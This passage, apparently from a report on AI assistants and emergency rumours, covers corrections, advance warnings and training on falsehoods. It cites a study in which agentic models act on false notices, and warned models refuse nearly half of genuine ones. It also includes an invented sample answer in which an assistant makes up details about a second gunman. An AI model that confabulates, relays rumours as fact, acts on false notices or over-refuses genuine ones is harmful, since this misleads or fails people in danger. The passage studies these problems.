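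The practice is untested in assistants, although Warren and colleagues tried one possible sentence on users. Its main danger is that early reports of a real emergency also rest on little evidence. The first true report of a burst dam may come from one resident and a local radio station, and a warning could lead someone downstream to wait for confirmation. Robertson and colleagues cite evidence that warnings about unfamiliar sources can slightly reduce trust in accurate ones. The warning should therefore describe the evidence without telling people to disregard it.

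### Correcting false answers

A correction has to change the assistant's later answers and reach the people who received the earlier ones. Retrieval can fix later answers if the correction is online and the assistant gives it enough weight. Full Fact saw several answers improve this way, but Grok repeated the Crabtree story hours after users had corrected it. A developer can also intervene by hand, such as by switching off summaries for a certain search. This is fast but depends on someone noticing the error.

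In principle, the company can reach people who have already read the false answer more easily than a newspaper can reach its readers. It may still have a record of the conversation and could add a notice to it or send an alert. Such notices would require the company to search private conversations for a particular claim, and a mistaken alert could spread a new falsehood. The tests described here partly covered correcting later answers but did not include notifying earlier users.

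### Warning models in advance

Developers can do something close to prebunking by putting a warning in a model's instructions before it reads anything false. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five models that could act for a user, for example by making payments or changing a calendar. The models rated the credibility of 196 false notices and 196 genuine ones, and after rating each notice they received a request to act on it. The table shows how often they did what the notice said.

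| Model | False notices, no warning | False notices, warning | Genuine notices, no warning | Genuine notices, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

The warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. But Gemini, which had the largest relative improvement, also stopped acting on almost half of the genuine notices it would otherwise have followed. How much this matters depends on how common false notices are. If 100 of 1,000 notices were false, the warning would prevent 22 harmful actions by Gemini and block 369 legitimate ones. During an evacuation, when most official notices are genuine, the warning could do much more harm than good.

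Adding examples of false messages and their refutations, as prebunking often does for people, worked no better than the plain warning. Asking for a credibility rating was itself useful, since harmful actions were 15 percentage points more common on average without it. But even when the models rated a false notice as untrustworthy, they acted on it 27% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. Advance warnings have been only partly tested, because the experiment measured actions instead of false answers.

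Developers can also train a model on known falsehoods. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) paired 1,611 false claims with fact-checkers' corrections and mixed them with about 30,000 ordinary questions and answers. Four small models trained on this mix rejected an average of 76.0% of new false claims, up from 45.8%.

Much of this protection seems to depend on the topic. When Raza and colleagues trained a model only on health claims, it rejected 84.2% of false health claims but 61.8% of false political ones. A rumor about a new attack would resemble the training examples even less. The researchers leave it to later work to test whether the training makes models reject legitimate questions that sound like misinformation.

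The wording of corrections also matters. Models trained on articles that tell a false story can state it as fact, even when a notice above the story says it is false. They learn much better from sentences that deny the claim directly, such as "The dam did not burst." Training on labeled falsehoods has been tested directly on familiar kinds of claims, but not on breaking news.

### Calming anxiety

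Officials try to calm people partly because very anxious people repeat rumors without considering whether they are true. No study described here has identified a similar anxiety in models that makes them guess and that reassurance could reduce. Telling a model to stay calm may change its tone or even its answer, as any change of wording might, but it doesn't supply missing knowledge or change the scoring that rewards guesses.

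Calming the user might help, because a calmer person could ask a less leading question and accept that nobody knows yet. Nahar and colleagues offer indirect support. They measured participants' need for closure, a lasting preference for definite answers, with statements such as "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People who scored high on it were worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points for people who scored low. But need for closure is a personality trait, not fear, and the researchers did not try to reduce it.

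Calming users is untested and carries a risk, because an assistant usually can't support a reassurance such as "You are safe". The CDC advises acknowledging that an event is frightening and suggesting something useful to do, which an assistant can do without guessing about the danger.

### An answer an hour after an attack

The following example is an invented illustration. At 5:10 p.m., a man opens fire in a city's Central Station. At 5:40, the police post that they have arrested one man and do not yet know whether anyone else was involved. Meanwhile, people on social media are writing that a second gunman escaped in a white van. At 6:10, a resident asks an assistant why the police let the second gunman get away. An assistant without any of these measures might answer:

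> Officers had not yet sealed the north exit when the second gunman ran out and left in a white van. Police are searching for him. Residents should stay alert.

The van is a relayed claim from social media, and if there was no second gunman, it is a relayed falsehood. The unsealed exit and the police search are confabulations. The resident asked for a reason, none was available, and the model supplied one. With the measures in place, the answer might be:

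> The police have not reported a second gunman. At 5:40 p.m. they said they had arrested one man and did not yet know whether anyone else was involved. People are posting about a man in a white van, but I found no named witness or official source for those posts. It is now 6:10 and there are few reliable reports, so this could change. I know this is frightening if you are nearby. The police are asking people to stay away from Central Station and are posting updates on their website, linked below. If you saw the van, it would help to call them.

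Retrieval supplies the police statement and its time. An instruction to check the question for unsupported assumptions produces the first sentence, and an instruction to report what is unknown produces the second. The search tool's count of independent sources triggers the warning about limited information. The link leads to the office responsible for the investigation. The answer has to repeat the rumor to address it, but this does less harm than in a public announcement because the resident has already heard it.

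The second answer is more than twice as long as the first, and some readers will find it less satisfying. If the police confirmed a second gunman at 6:25, the answer would still be an accurate account of what was known at 6:10, but it would be dangerously out of date. A resident who had closed the app would not know unless the company sent an update. The answer also depends on the police having posted something by 5:40. If they had said nothing, the assistant could have reported only that there was no official information yet, and the story about the van would have been the only account available.
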